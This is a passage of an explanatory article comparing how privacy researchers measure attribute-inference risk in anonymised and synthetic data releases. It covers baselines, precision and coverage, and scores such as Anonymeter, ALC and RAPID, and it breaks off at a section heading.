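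In the same data, the models could predict four of the six categorical attributes with perfect precision if they abstained on harder cases. So an attack can be right every time it makes a prediction and still reveal nothing private. Francis and Wagner compare this to predicting that a professor has a PhD.

The baselines can lead to opposite verdicts on the same attack. Take an invented attack that is right about 80 percent of the people in the data:

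| Baseline | Baseline success | Apparent gain of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 60% | 20 points |
| Same attack on held-out people | 70% | 10 points |
| Best model on the original data without the target | 85% | none |

The last two rows disagree because they use different baselines. People in the data are ten points more exposed than outsiders here, and the two groups differ only in that one group's records went into the release. By Yeom and colleagues' measure, taking part has therefore reduced their privacy. By Francis's measure it has not, because a good analyst with everyone else's original records could have predicted each person's value even more accurately. But nobody outside the publisher has those records. A release that blurs general patterns and still leaks some individual values could pass Francis's test and fail the held-out one, so a publisher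 has reason to run both. Francis's baseline helps show that an attack has found something beyond any statistical inference, while the held-out baseline helps show whether a person would have been safer out of the data.

### How the baseline changed the warfarin result

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that doctors can use to set the dose from a patient's clinical history, demographics and genetic markers. They used the model in reverse, to infer a genetic marker from a patient's age, race, height, weight and dose. Their attack predicted the marker 22 percent more accurately than someone who knew only how common each variant is. They concluded that releasing the model put patients' privacy at risk.

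The original researchers had also run the attack on a validation set of patients whose records were not used to build the model. Francis and Wagner point out that this set gives a much better baseline, and that the improvement shrinks to 3 percent when measured against it. Francis concludes that the original study was wrong about the model.

The reanalysis shows that very little of the 22 percent came from patients' own records. The figure still roughly describes what the model's release gave to a poorly informed attacker, because it compares an attacker who has the model with one who has only published gene frequencies. The 3 percent is also an average, so the model could expose a few patients much more than the rest. Using data on 4,819 warfarin patients, Yeom and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage grew as they made the model fit its training records more closely, so the small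 3 percent gap is specific to one model and can't be generalised to all warfarin models.

Sometimes the missing baseline is what the attacker already knew. In 2017 Xu and colleagues reported that they could recover people's movements from anonymised mobile phone counts with an accuracy of 73 to 91 percent. They also described the recovered traces as easy to link to a person by the two most frequent locations, usually home and work. Francis and Wagner reply that someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in one of those two places 75 percent of the time, so an attacker who already knows both places knows most of the trace before seeing the data. Francis and Wagner could not obtain the data to check whether this explained the accuracy, but Xu and colleagues had not ruled it out. A similar omission was later central to the dispute over the 2010 US census.

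### Attacks compared with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans made the most thorough attempt to distinguish between what an attacker learns from a person's record and what the attacker could have guessed without it. Their experimental design carries over to released tables, although their numerical results don't carry over directly because they attacked trained models.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) used 925,128 Texas hospital records and 1,676,013 US census records. For each set, they trained a neural network on 50,000 people. They then gave an attacker partial records of 10,000 people from the training data. The attacker had to pick out those most likely to have a sensitive value, which was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data and Asian race in the census data. The researchers measured the precision of the attacker's 100 most confident picks, meaning the share that were correct.

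Jayaraman and Evans compared attacks on the model with an attacker who had no access to it and trained an imputation network on other people's records. They varied how many of these records each attacker had. In the table, both kinds of model attack also use the imputation results. About 28 percent of the hospital patients were Hispanic, so picking patients at random would be right about 28 percent of the time.

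| Records of other people | Imputation only | Plus queries to the model | Plus the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from access to the model, but one with 50 records who could read the activity of individual neurons achieved twice the precision of imputation. The first row supports the view that attribute inference is mostly imputation, while the last row shows that this view depends heavily on assuming a well-informed attacker.

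The researchers then tested whether the extra success in the lower rows came from the targets' own records. Over five runs on the hospital data, the attack on the internals identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. After the researchers deleted those patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 remained just as exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. Training with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 1, did not help either. The attack on the internals scored 49 percent on people in the training data and 48 percent on people outside it.

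Under Yeom and colleagues' definition, the attacker's advantage here is one point, and the model leaks almost nothing about its training records. This advantage measures the effect of including a person's own record in the training data. Publishing the model still raised the precision of an attacker with only 50 records by 22 points.

### When the attacker chooses what to claim

So far the target has been fixed in advance. A real attacker may instead search a release and claim whatever seems easiest to get right, which makes the right baseline less obvious. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with images. Suppose each image in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability one half, and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. An attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa has achieved nothing, since anyone could have guessed it was there.

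The obvious baseline is the success rate of the best fixed guess that someone could make without seeing the output. For a large image dataset, that guess is that it contains the Mona Lisa, which is almost always right. The baseline is then close to 100 percent, and even an attacker who recovers a private citizen's photograph can't beat it. The same problem would arise with a table if attackers may choose their targets. Someone who guesses only about construction workers sets a baseline of 98 percent, and an attacker who read off the diagnoses of ordinary patients would not be counted as causing a loss of privacy unless they beat that rate.

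Their solution, which they call Narcissus resiliency after the youth who fell in love with his own reflection, makes each attacker the baseline for that same attacker. The attacker sees the output computed from the real data and makes a claim. The researchers check the claim against the real data, and then check the identical claim against a fresh dataset drawn from the same population, which the attacker knows nothing about. A system passes if, for every possible attacker,

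P(claim holds for the real data) ≤ e^ε × P(same claim holds for a fresh dataset) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set how much difference to tolerate. The Mona Lisa is in both datasets, so claiming it proves nothing. A citizen's photograph is in the real data and almost certainly not in the fresh one, so an attacker who can often produce such a photograph shows that the system leaks.

The rule also accounts for lucky guesses. If the data are random zeros and ones and an attacker claims to know ten particular entries, the claim holds for a fresh dataset one time in 1,024, so the attacker has to do noticeably better than that. Cohen and colleagues show that differential privacy and resistance to membership inference are both special cases of their definition. The tester still has to decide what counts as a valid claim for each kind of data, such as how close a predicted income must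 be to the true one.

### Relatives and duplicate records

The argument about outsiders assumes that the outsider has no connection to anyone in the data. Francis gives the example of Mary, who is in the data, and Nate, who isn't but whose details are identical to hers. A model trained on Mary's record will predict Nate very well. The tester attributes this accuracy to general knowledge and sets the baseline too high, which makes real leaks look harmless.

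Such connections are common. Spouses share an address and often a joint account, and a household income in one partner's record also describes the other. If Nate is Mary's husband, the data can still contain information about him after his row is removed. The premise that a release can't violate an outsider's privacy is then false for him, and the baseline is invalid too. Francis advises testers to remove all of the target's records and, in a social network, every link to the target.

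If only 1 percent of held-out people have a double in the data, the baseline is off by about one percentage point at most. To test the extreme case, Francis gave every held-out person a double. He used the 109 categorical columns of nine datasets as hidden attributes, picked people with uncommon values, removed each person's record, and put 1, 2, 5 or 10 copies of it back into the training data. A random forest with default settings learned from the copies, and the baseline rose substantially.

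Francis then required the forest to base each prediction on at least ten rows, and one or two copies now made little difference. But this forest also predicted about 10 percent worse when there were no copies, so it set the baseline too low and would overstate the loss of privacy. In the earlier experiment with the bank customers, Francis and Wagner had used simpler models and duplicated 10, 50 and then 100 percent of the records, and the baseline barely moved except for two attributes.

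A publisher can easily find and delete exact copies. Relatives resemble each other in only some columns, and neither experiment covers them. Anonymising the data before computing the baseline tends to hide these connections, which is one reason to prefer the held-out baseline to Francis's own.

### What the attacker did not know before

Every baseline computed from people outside the dataset assumes that the attacker already has population knowledge, which a real attacker may have lacked before the release. In Jayaraman and Evans's hospital data, the attacker who used only imputation trained on real records of other people, much as an attacker with a released table would. Precision rose from 24 to 62 percent when the number of these records increased from 50 to 5,000. None of the records belonged to a target, so a held-out test would show no privacy loss, although the targets' ethnicity had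 become much easier to guess.

Francis answers that the baseline was never meant to describe a real attacker. Nobody can list what every possible attacker knows, so an ideal baseline marks what would be harmless even if the attacker had all the original data except the target's record. Jayaraman and Evans attribute to the computer scientist Frank McSherry the related view that learning about a population is just science. A rule against releases that improve anyone's guesses about anyone would forbid every useful release.

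Jayaraman and Evans accept this only where the population's statistics are already public. Otherwise, they think a release that makes guesses about individuals much more accurate is a legitimate cause for alarm. They cite Graham Cormode, who argued in 2011 that such inferences are a privacy risk whether or not the person was in the data.

Francis also suggests that if an ideal baseline can reach 95 percent, the attribute was arguably not very private before the release. This argument holds for the sex of construction workers, because the pattern is common knowledge. It is much weaker for a pattern found only in a hospital's confidential records. There, the baseline reaches 95 percent because it was trained on those records, which nobody outside the hospital could have used before the release.

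A publisher can measure the two effects separately. The difference in attack accuracy between people in the data and people held out of it indicates how much the anonymisation method leaks about individuals, and a better method can reduce it. The improvement over what outsiders could predict before publication indicates how much they learn from the release, and the publisher can reduce it only by publishing less or restricting who gets the data. Comparing the attack with guessing the most common value combines the two effects, so the publisher can't tell which remedy would work.

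### Harm to people who were never in the data

Francis and Wagner concede that a data release can harm people whose records it doesn't include. If a dataset shows that smokers have higher health costs, an insurer may raise the premiums of a smoker who never took part in the study. They consider this a harm to the smoker but not a violation of privacy.

The disagreement is partly about what privacy protects. If it protects people's control over their own records, Francis and Wagner are right, since nobody used the smoker's record. If it protects people from others learning things they would rather keep to themselves, the source of the inference hardly matters. On that view, if an employer infers that a woman is pregnant, it makes no difference to her whether the inference came from her own record or from ten thousand other women's. Jayaraman and Evans say much the same of anyone harmed by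 such an inference. They add that people can avoid being exposed by their own records if they withhold their data, but have no way to avoid being exposed by other people's.

One reply is that the harm comes from what the insurer or employer does, so rules about pricing and hiring would address it better than rules about data releases. Such rules would cover every source of the inference, including the company's own customer files. Suppressing the data would also deprive doctors and governments of the link between smoking and health costs, which is useful to them. But rules about pricing and hiring have to exist and work, and people often never learn that anyone made a prediction about them.

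Not every pattern is general scientific knowledge, because some rest on very few people. The rows that exposed Bob's cancer, for instance, reveal a lot about the four patients in them and little about their neighbours. Testing predictions on people left out of the dataset shows the difference. A rule that describes a whole population predicts them as well as it predicts people in the dataset, while a rule drawn from four patients fits those four and fails on the rest, which produces a gap in accuracy between the two groups.

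## How do precision and recall measure an attack?

The gap between people in the data and people outside it is the difference between the attack's success rates on the two groups, so its size depends on how the tester measures success. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most obvious measure, but it is close to useless for a rare attribute.

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have a condition. An attack names 40 people as having it and is right about 30 of them.

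| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack names them | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Attack does not | 70 | 890 | 960 |

Precision is 30/40, or 75 percent, and recall is 30/100, or 30 percent. Accuracy also counts the 890 people whom the attack correctly left out, which makes it (30 + 890)/1,000, or 92 percent. Someone with no information could answer "no" for everybody and score 90 percent. The attack exposes 30 patients, yet its accuracy is only two points higher than that of a method that exposes nobody. Francis and Wagner prefer precision because an attacker wants to know what a person's value is, and learns almost nothing from a correct "no" about a rare disease.

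### Precision falls as a value gets rarer

Precision depends on the attack and also on how common the value is among the people attacked, its prevalence. Take an attack that finds 80 percent of the people with a condition and wrongly names 5 percent of the people without it, and run it on 10,000 people:

| Prevalence | Patients found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
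| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

In every row, the attack correctly identifies 80 percent of patients and wrongly labels 5 percent of healthy people as patients. As patients become rarer, the healthy people it mislabels soon outnumber the patients it identifies.

A tester can therefore get almost any precision by choosing the test group. If half the group has the condition, the test's precision is 94 percent, even if only one person in a hundred has it in the population the attacker would face. Francis and Wagner found this mistake in nearly the whole literature on membership inference, where usually half the test group are members. In their example, an attack finds every member and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-members. Its precision is 95 percent when half the targets are members and about 17 percent when one in a hundred is.

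A simulation in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the group the targets come from can distort the result. It simulated the estimated 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa and made a synthetic table from 1,000 of them. An attacker guessed that a target was among the 1,000 if the target's age and sex matched a synthetic row. When the targets all had HIV, 46 percent of the guesses were right. When they came from all 322,835 young people in the city, 0.3 percent were right. Matching on age and sex did no better than guessing, so both figures reflect only the share of the group that was among the 1,000. The 0.3 percent applies to an attacker who hopes to discover the diagnosis, because the 46 percent assumes the attacker already knows that every target has HIV.

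### Recall and coverage

Recall is the share of people with a given value whom the attacker correctly names, while coverage is the share of all targets for whom the attacker makes a prediction. If the attack on the 1,000 people makes no prediction about those it doesn't name, its coverage is 40/1,000, or 4 percent, while its recall is still 30 percent. Multiplying coverage by precision gives the share of all targets whom the attacker names correctly, here 3 percent.

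The literature confuses recall with coverage. Francis and Wagner (2025) define "recall" as predictions divided by attempts, which is coverage. Their earlier paper calls a similar quantity the "prediction rate", but its formula counts only correct predictions, while its test procedure counts all predictions. A "recall of 0.01" may therefore mean in one paper that the attack found one patient in a hundred, and in another that it made no prediction for 99 targets in a hundred.

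Coverage is more practical than recall when the hidden attribute has many values, because recall is a separate figure for each value, such as each level of education, while coverage is one figure for all of them.

Attackers have good reason to abstain when they are unsure. Francis and Wagner cite a well-known re-identification study of Netflix users in which the attackers were highly confident about only 2 of 50 people, and a study of online students with 3 confident matches out of 135. Averaging the success rate over all targets could have made both attacks look harmless. The attackers could not have picked out those few people beforehand, because they could identify them only by the strength of the match.

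The confidence threshold does this sorting. Suppose an attacker guesses the occupation group of 10,000 people and ranks the guesses by the classifier's confidence:

| Guesses the attacker keeps | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 6,200 | 62% | 100% |
| The surest 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 10% |
| The surest 100 | 95 | 95% | 1% |

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores track correctness, raises precision. It also leaves the tester fewer predictions from which to estimate precision. If 95 out of 100 predictions are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for precision runs from about 89 to 98 percent.

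### Anonymeter makes the attacker guess every time

Many evaluations ignore the lower rows of that table. A widely cited example is Anonymeter, an open-source tool that Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022). The publisher splits the original data in two and makes the synthetic table from one part only. Anonymeter then guesses each target's hidden value from the closest synthetic row, both for people in that part and for held-out people, and calculates

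R = (success on people in the data − success on held-out people) / (1 − success on held-out people)

The denominator of R is the largest improvement any attacker could still make. If the attack is right about 90 percent of the people in the data and 80 percent of people outside it, R is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

Anonymeter also runs an attack that guesses at random. If the real attack does no better, the tool marks the result as invalid, because a failed attack doesn't show that the data is safe. On a differentially private version of a Texas hospital dataset, only 60 percent of the inference attacks passed this check. Giomi and colleagues also say that any test based on attacks gives a lower bound on the risk, since a better attack may exist.

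To check the score, they built tables that mixed a known share of the original records with records of other people. The reported risk rose in proportion to that share and roughly equalled it once the attacker knew ten to twenty attributes. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, planted leaks to test the main privacy measures for synthetic data and found that most of them tracked the inserted risk.

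Because of this proportionality, an R of 0.01 can mean either that the table exposes everyone very slightly or that it copies one record in a hundred and exposes those people completely. Anonymeter can't distinguish the two because it makes the attacker guess about everybody. In the occupation example, if the attack is right for 60 percent of held-out people, R is (0.62 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.05. The hundred people about whom the attacker is 95 percent sure barely affect R.

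### The precision-recall coefficient

A tester who tries several thresholds gets a precision and a coverage for each, and has to decide which pair is the most dangerous. Francis and Wagner ask, for instance, whether 90 percent precision at 20 percent coverage is more dangerous than 95 percent precision at 5 percent coverage.

The standard way to combine precision and recall is the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. If coverage replaces recall, an attack that makes predictions about a tenth of the people and is always right has an F1 of 0.18. An attack that makes predictions about everyone and is right one time in ten has the same score. Francis and Wagner reject F1 because the first attack is a clear privacy risk and the second almost certainly is not. They also considered weighted versions of F1 that favour precision, but found them too hard to adjust.

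Their own score is the precision-recall coefficient, or PRC. With P for precision and C for coverage:

PRC = P × [1 − (log C / log C_min)^α] if C is above C_min

PRC = C otherwise

The constant C_min is the coverage below which precision no longer counts. Francis and Wagner suggest 0.0001, or one target in ten thousand. The constant α controls how suddenly the penalty for low coverage sets in, and they use 3.

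The logarithms count tenfold drops. Going from full coverage to 0.0001 takes four of them. At a coverage of 1 percent, the attack has gone through two of the four, so the ratio is 0.5. Cubing it gives 0.125, and the attack loses an eighth of its score. With α at 1 it would lose half. At the suggested settings the penalty looks like this:

| Coverage | Precision is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
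| 10% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0 |

Coverage has little effect on the coefficient until it falls to about 1 percent, where the effect becomes large. The coefficient is about 0.90 for an attack with 90 percent precision at 20 percent coverage and 0.92 for one with 95 percent precision at 5 percent coverage, so the more selective attack is a slightly greater threat to privacy.

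### The anonymity loss coefficient

The anonymity loss coefficient, or ALC, compares the attack with the baseline in the same way as Anonymeter:

ALC = (PRC of the attack − PRC of the baseline) / (1 − PRC of the baseline)

The baseline is again the best model trained on the original data without the target, and it too may abstain. The tester calculates the PRC at each threshold and uses the highest value for the attack and the highest for the baseline. An ALC of 1 means a perfect attack, and an ALC of 0 or less means the attack does no better than the baseline.

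In the occupation example, suppose the baseline is right about 60 percent of people at full coverage and cannot improve its score by abstaining. The attack's surest hundred guesses then give

PRC = 0.95 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.83

ALC = (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.58

| Coverage | Precision | PRC | ALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

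A tester who looked only at full coverage would report 0.05 and call the table safe. If the baseline were also right on 90 percent of its most confident tenth of guesses, its PRC would be 0.89 and the ALC would be negative.

Dividing by the remaining room exaggerates small differences near the top of the scale. A rise in precision from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as a loss of 0.9, though it could easily be measurement error. To limit this, Francis and Wagner use the midpoint of the confidence interval instead of the measured precision. In the example, 95 correct guesses out of 100 then count as 0.93, which lowers the ALC from 0.58 to 0.54.

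Francis and Wagner's examples of the PRC scale are inconsistent with the α of 3 they give. They list three attacks that should all have a PRC of 0.5: perfect precision at a coverage of 1 in 676, 60 percent precision at 1 in 43, and 50 percent precision at full coverage. These figures fit an α of 2. With α at 3, perfect precision scores 0.5 at a coverage of about 1 in 1,500, and 60 percent precision at about 1 in 160. A publisher who relied on the printed figures would underrate selective attacks, since perfect precision at 1 in 676 scores about 0.65 when α is 3.

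The best attack score and the best baseline score may also come from guesses about different people. Suppose the baseline is 95 percent right about the tenth of the population whose values can be predicted from their other attributes, and the attack is 95 percent right about a different tenth, whose values only their own records could reveal. The PRCs are equal and the ALC is zero, although the release has exposed the second group. Francis and Wagner defend the comparison by arguing that a real attacker never learns which guesses were right and knows only how often they are right on average.

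Francis and Wagner's earlier measure, precision improvement, avoids this problem. It uses the same ratio with plain precision, and tests the baseline on the same people the attack made predictions about. Precision improvement is 0.35/0.40, or 0.88, if the baseline is right about 60 of the hundred exposed people, but only 0.5 if the baseline is right about 90. The measure ignores coverage, so coverage has to be reported beside it.

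### How often the two methods disagree

Francis and Wagner tested their new measure against the older practice, which they modelled on Anonymeter. It takes its baseline from an anonymised table made without the targets and requires a guess for every target. They used nine public datasets, each cut to at most 30,000 rows, and made two altered versions of each by randomly swapping values within columns, 20 percent of them in one version and 80 percent in the other. They ran their best-row-match attack in 8,883 configurations, each with one hidden attribute and a set of known attributes chosen so that most people's combination was unique. They rated an ALC below 0.5 as safe, from 0.5 to 0.75 as at risk, and above 0.75 as serious.

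With 80 percent of the values swapped, both methods rated every attack safe. With 20 percent swapped, they often disagreed:

| New measure | Older method | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | Safe | 2,154 (24.2%) |
| Serious | Safe | 110 (1.2%) |
| Safe | At risk | 135 (1.5%) |
| Safe | Serious | 1 (0.01%) |

The older method rated 2,264 of the 8,883 attacks (25.5 percent) safe when the new one rated them at risk or serious. These attacks came from six of the nine datasets. Francis and Wagner then kept their new baseline but again required a guess for every target. This version rated 1,522 attacks (17.1 percent of the total) safe that the full measure rated at risk or serious, so ignoring coverage explains much of the disagreement.

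The experiment can't show which method is right, because it doesn't independently establish which attacks would harm anyone. Francis and Wagner call the older ratings incorrect, but this assumes that their own measure and threshold are right. The experiment also swaps only a fifth of the values, which leaves many rows nearly intact and so suits an attack that looks for the closest row. Francis and Wagner say they meant to compare the measures, not to judge realistic anonymisation.

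Their software also changes the prevalence. When one value dominates a column, it removes people who have that value until they make up half the targets. For a condition that 5 percent of people have, half the test group would then be patients. An attack that finds 80 percent of patients and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would have 94 percent precision in that group, against 46 percent in the real population. The change also raises the baseline's precision, so the comparison between the attack and the baseline may be more reliable than the precision figures.

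### Why 0.5?

Francis and Wagner intend an ALC of 0.5 as a first filter. A publisher can release the data without further thought if the ALC is below 0.5, but someone should examine the case if it is above. They argue that one of three things protects people below 0.5. The attacker may still be unsure, as when precision rises from a baseline of 5 percent to about 53 percent. The baseline may be so high that the attack adds little, as when precision rises from 90 to 95 percent. Or coverage may be so low that nobody would bother with the attack. At a coverage of one in a thousand, the ALC is still only 0.5 when precision rises from 20 to 96 percent.

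Whether low coverage deters an attacker depends on whom the attacker is after. Someone who wants to know one neighbour's diagnosis will give up on a method that works for one person in a thousand. But a fraudster who will take any victim could run the method on ten million people and keep the ten thousand confident guesses, 96 percent of which would be right. Low coverage does not make those ten thousand people any safer. In an extreme case, a release of 30,000 records that reveals three people's diagnoses with certainty has a coverage of 0.0001, and its PRC is practically zero.

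The measured risk also depends on the denominator used for coverage. Suppose a table has 10,000 people and an attacker who knows salaries targets only the 50 highest earners. The attacker makes predictions about 40 of them with 95 percent precision, while the baseline guesses about all 50 and is right 60 percent of the time. Francis and Wagner allow the tester to calculate coverage within either the chosen group or the whole table. Within the group, the attack covers 80 percent and the baseline 100 percent, giving an ALC of 0.88, which is serious. Within the table, they cover 0.4 and 0.5 percent, giving an ALC of about 0.50, which is on the border of safe. The group figure better describes the danger to high earners, since the attacker can recognise them in advance.

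Francis and Wagner say that the threshold and the weighting are their own judgment. They know of no reported malicious attack on anonymised data, so there is no record of harm that anyone could use to calibrate a threshold. They leave the final choice to publishers and data protection authorities.

### Scores without a held-out baseline

Other common scores measure how well an attacker can predict sensitive values, without a comparison with held-out people. The simplest is described in *Privacy Against Inference*, part of the documentation for SDV, a popular synthetic data toolkit. It is 1 if the attacker guesses no sensitive value correctly and 0 if the attacker guesses them all. A table showing that most construction workers are men would score close to 0, the worst possible score, on their sex, though it reveals nothing about any particular worker. SDV labels its inference measures as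 beta and recommends correct attribution probability as better studied.

Correct attribution probability is the share of released rows matching the target on every known attribute that also have the target's true value. In the town's table of twelve rows, five match Carla, and four of these show a high income. Her score is 0.8 if she does have a high income and 0.2 if she doesn't. Only one row matches David, so his score is either 1 or 0. The tester averages the scores over everyone. The calculation is easy to audit. According to SDV, it is related to k-anonymity and ℓ-diversity, which also concern groups of matching rows. But a score based on one matching row counts as much as a score based on fifty, and someone with no exact match has no group to calculate a score from, even if a classifier could easily predict their value from similar rows.

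Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, replace the matching rows with a trained model. The tester trains a classifier, by default a random forest of 500 trees, on the released table and applies it to everyone in the original data. For each person, g is the probability that the model gives to the true value, and b is the share of people in the original data who have that value. The person's score is

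r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

RAPID is the share of people whose r is above a threshold, by default 0.3. If 60 percent of people are healthy and the model gives three healthy people probabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55 of being healthy, their r values are 0.25, 0.63 and −0.13. Only the second is above 0.3, so one person counts as at risk and RAPID is one third. In a US census extract of 32,561 people, with income above $50,000 as the hidden attribute, Templ and colleagues found about 72 percent at risk, but under 5 percent with a threshold of 0.9.

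Subtracting b stops a value from looking like a leak merely because it is common. But b ignores the known attributes, so general patterns still count in full. Templ and colleagues intend this because they want to measure how often an attacker could be confidently right. They leave the effect of a person's own record to other measures, although their software can also run the test on held-out people.

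The score also flags some people whom the attacker would get wrong. If 1 percent of people have a diagnosis and the model gives a patient a 35 percent chance of having it, r is 0.34 and the patient counts as at risk. The attacker's best guess may still be "no diagnosis". Flagging the patient is defensible, since a jump from 1 to 35 percent could be valuable to an insurer, but the attacker hasn't made a confident, correct inference. In simulations, about a quarter of people were flagged even when the relationships between the attributes were pure noise. Templ and colleagues suggest shuffling the hidden column and recalculating RAPID many times, then choosing a threshold at which the real result clearly exceeds the shuffled ones.

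For numbers such as income, RAPID counts every prediction within 10 percent of the truth, without subtracting those that guessing alone would get right. Someone who guessed 170 centimetres for every adult's height would be within 10 percent for most of them, so RAPID would report most adults as at risk.

The measure in the RAPID paper is not a worst-case bound on risk, since a stronger classifier could predict better. The paper's main text says this, but its abstract describes the measure as an upper bound.

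Two hypothetical cases show how differently these scores behave. In the first, half of the people in the table are men, but 98 percent of the construction workers are. The release lets an attacker predict construction workers' sex equally well whether or not they are in the data. In the second, 60 percent of 10,000 people have the more common of two values, and nothing predicts who has which, except that the release exposes the values of 100 people. The attacker can identify these 100 by how confident the predictions are, and gets 95 percent of them right.

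| Score | Construction workers | 100 people exposed among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution probability | 0.96 | 0.52, the same as without the leak |
| RAPID | 98% at risk | about 1% at risk |
| Anonymeter | 0 | 0.01 |
| ALC | 0 | 0.58 |

Correct attribution probability and RAPID indicate a risk for the construction workers, although no one's record has leaked. Anonymeter correctly stays at zero there but barely rises for the hundred exposed people. The ALC separates the cases as intended, but it relies on two constants and a threshold that nobody has calibrated. Unlike some other scores, none of the four gives extra weight to guessing a rare value correctly.

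### What a panel of experts could agree on

Thees, Müller and Templ (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, note that the field has no standard set of measures, and use both correct attribution probability and RAPID. Pilgram and colleagues tried to settle this by asking thirteen specialists, including Francis, to rate eleven recommendations in three anonymous rounds during 2024. The panel agreed on ten. For attribute inference, it recommends that publishers test all records, take the baseline from held-out people, and consider both the attack's absolute success and its gain over the baseline.

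The panel would treat a large gain as unacceptable only if the absolute success is also high. Pilgram and colleagues illustrate this with AUROC, the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen person with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. An attack that scores 0.9 on people in the data and 0.6 on others has the same gain as one that scores 0.4 and 0.1, but 0.4 is worse than guessing, so only the first attack is a concern. The rule is sensible in that example, but it is harder to accept when a patient's probability of a rare diagnosis rises from 1 to 35 percent. That risk might well count as acceptable under the rule because the attacker would still be wrong about two times in three.

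The panel advises against testing only people who look vulnerable, such as those with rare values, because the tester may misjudge who is vulnerable. The tester can still use a confidence threshold, since it is applied after attacking everyone. But the framework has no guidance on how to weigh a precise attack on a few people against a less precise one on many, which is what the PRC was designed to do.

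Pilgram and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows more does not always do better. They simulated membership inference on ten health datasets, trying every combination of twenty attributes. Matching on all twenty gave a much lower maximum success than matching on fewer, because synthetic rows rarely agree with a real person on every attribute. For attacks that rely on exact matches, a publisher should therefore try many sets of known attributes. Because the generator is random, the panel asks for results both for the table to be released and for several others from the same generator.

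AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, so it is easy to compare across datasets, but it also doesn't show the fall in precision for rare values. The attack that finds 80 percent of patients with 5 percent false alarms has the same AUROC whether its precision is 64 percent or 14 percent. Francis and Wagner object to membership studies that report only curves of this kind, because readers usually can't tell from them how well an attack performs when it names only a few people and is nearly always right.

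The panel remained uncertain about one recommendation, a threshold of 0.2 for membership inference, which was the only one that proposed a number. Some members thought there was too little evidence for it, and others feared that publishers would adopt any suggested figure without considering how sensitive their own data are.

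## Which releases reveal most, about whom, and to which attackers?

Studies of attribute inference are hard to compare because each team picks its own attack, data and scoring method. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks on thirteen kinds of release, using five datasets, and scored most of the results the same way, so their benchmark can separate the effect of the release from the effect of the attack.

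They had first tested their attacks in the 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, an exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has teams attack anonymised tables, and they finished first. One round used records of Arizona residents from the 1940 census. The attackers knew seven attributes of each person and had to predict the other eighteen, each worth up to 100 points. Against one table, which NIST had anonymised by rank swapping, the winning entry scored 1,078 points out of 1,800, while the two rival entries on the scoreboard scored 245 each. Against the other eight tables it scored between 338 and 415, and the rivals between 220 and 248. (The scoreboard also gives the winning entry an average of 654, but the nine scores beside it average 437.)

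For the benchmark itself, Golob and colleagues mostly used Adult, an extract from 1994 US census data with 15 attributes per person. They added the Arizona records, a health survey about diabetes with 22 mostly yes-or-no attributes, a survey of business owners with 130 attributes, and a table of California housing figures. They turned samples of this data into releases in the following ways:

| Release | How the software makes it |
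|---|---|
| Cell suppression | Deletes every record whose combination of identifying attributes fewer than five people share, and leaves the rest unchanged |
| Rank swapping | Sorts the records, cuts them into blocks and shuffles the numeric columns within each block |
| Synthpop | Generates one column after another, each from a decision tree fitted to the earlier columns |
| ARF | Generates records from random forests |
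| CTGAN, TVAE | Generate records from neural networks |
| TabDDPM | Uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into records step by step |
| MST, AIM and four others | Generate records from deliberately noisy statistics, with differential privacy |

"Cell suppression" usually means blanking single values, but in the benchmark whole records disappear.

### A score that favours rare values

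The benchmark uses NIST's score, which gives more credit for correctly guessing rare values. A correct guess earns n / count points, where n is the number of people and count is the number who have the guessed value. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available.

If 100 of 1,000 people have a condition, a correct "yes" earns 1,000/100 = 10 points and a correct "no" earns 1,000/900 = 1.11 points. The 100 patients are worth 1,000 points in total, and so are the 900 healthy people. With n people, each value is worth n points in total, however many people have it, so an attribute with C possible values offers C × n points. Always guessing the most common value wins only the n points for that value, which is a score of 100/C percent. That is 50% for a yes-or-no attribute and 10% for an attribute with ten values.

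The score is therefore the unweighted average of the attack's recall on each value. An attack that finds 30 of the 100 patients and is right about 890 of the 900 others scores (30% + 98.9%)/2 ≈ 64%. Always answering "no" scores 50%, so the attack leads by 14 points, compared with 2 points when measured by accuracy.

The score ignores precision, so an attack that finds 80 percent of patients and wrongly flags 5 percent of people without the condition scores 87.5 no matter how rare the condition is. Like Anonymeter, the benchmark also requires the attacker to guess about every target, so it can miss attacks that are precise about only a few people.

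### The release matters more than the attack

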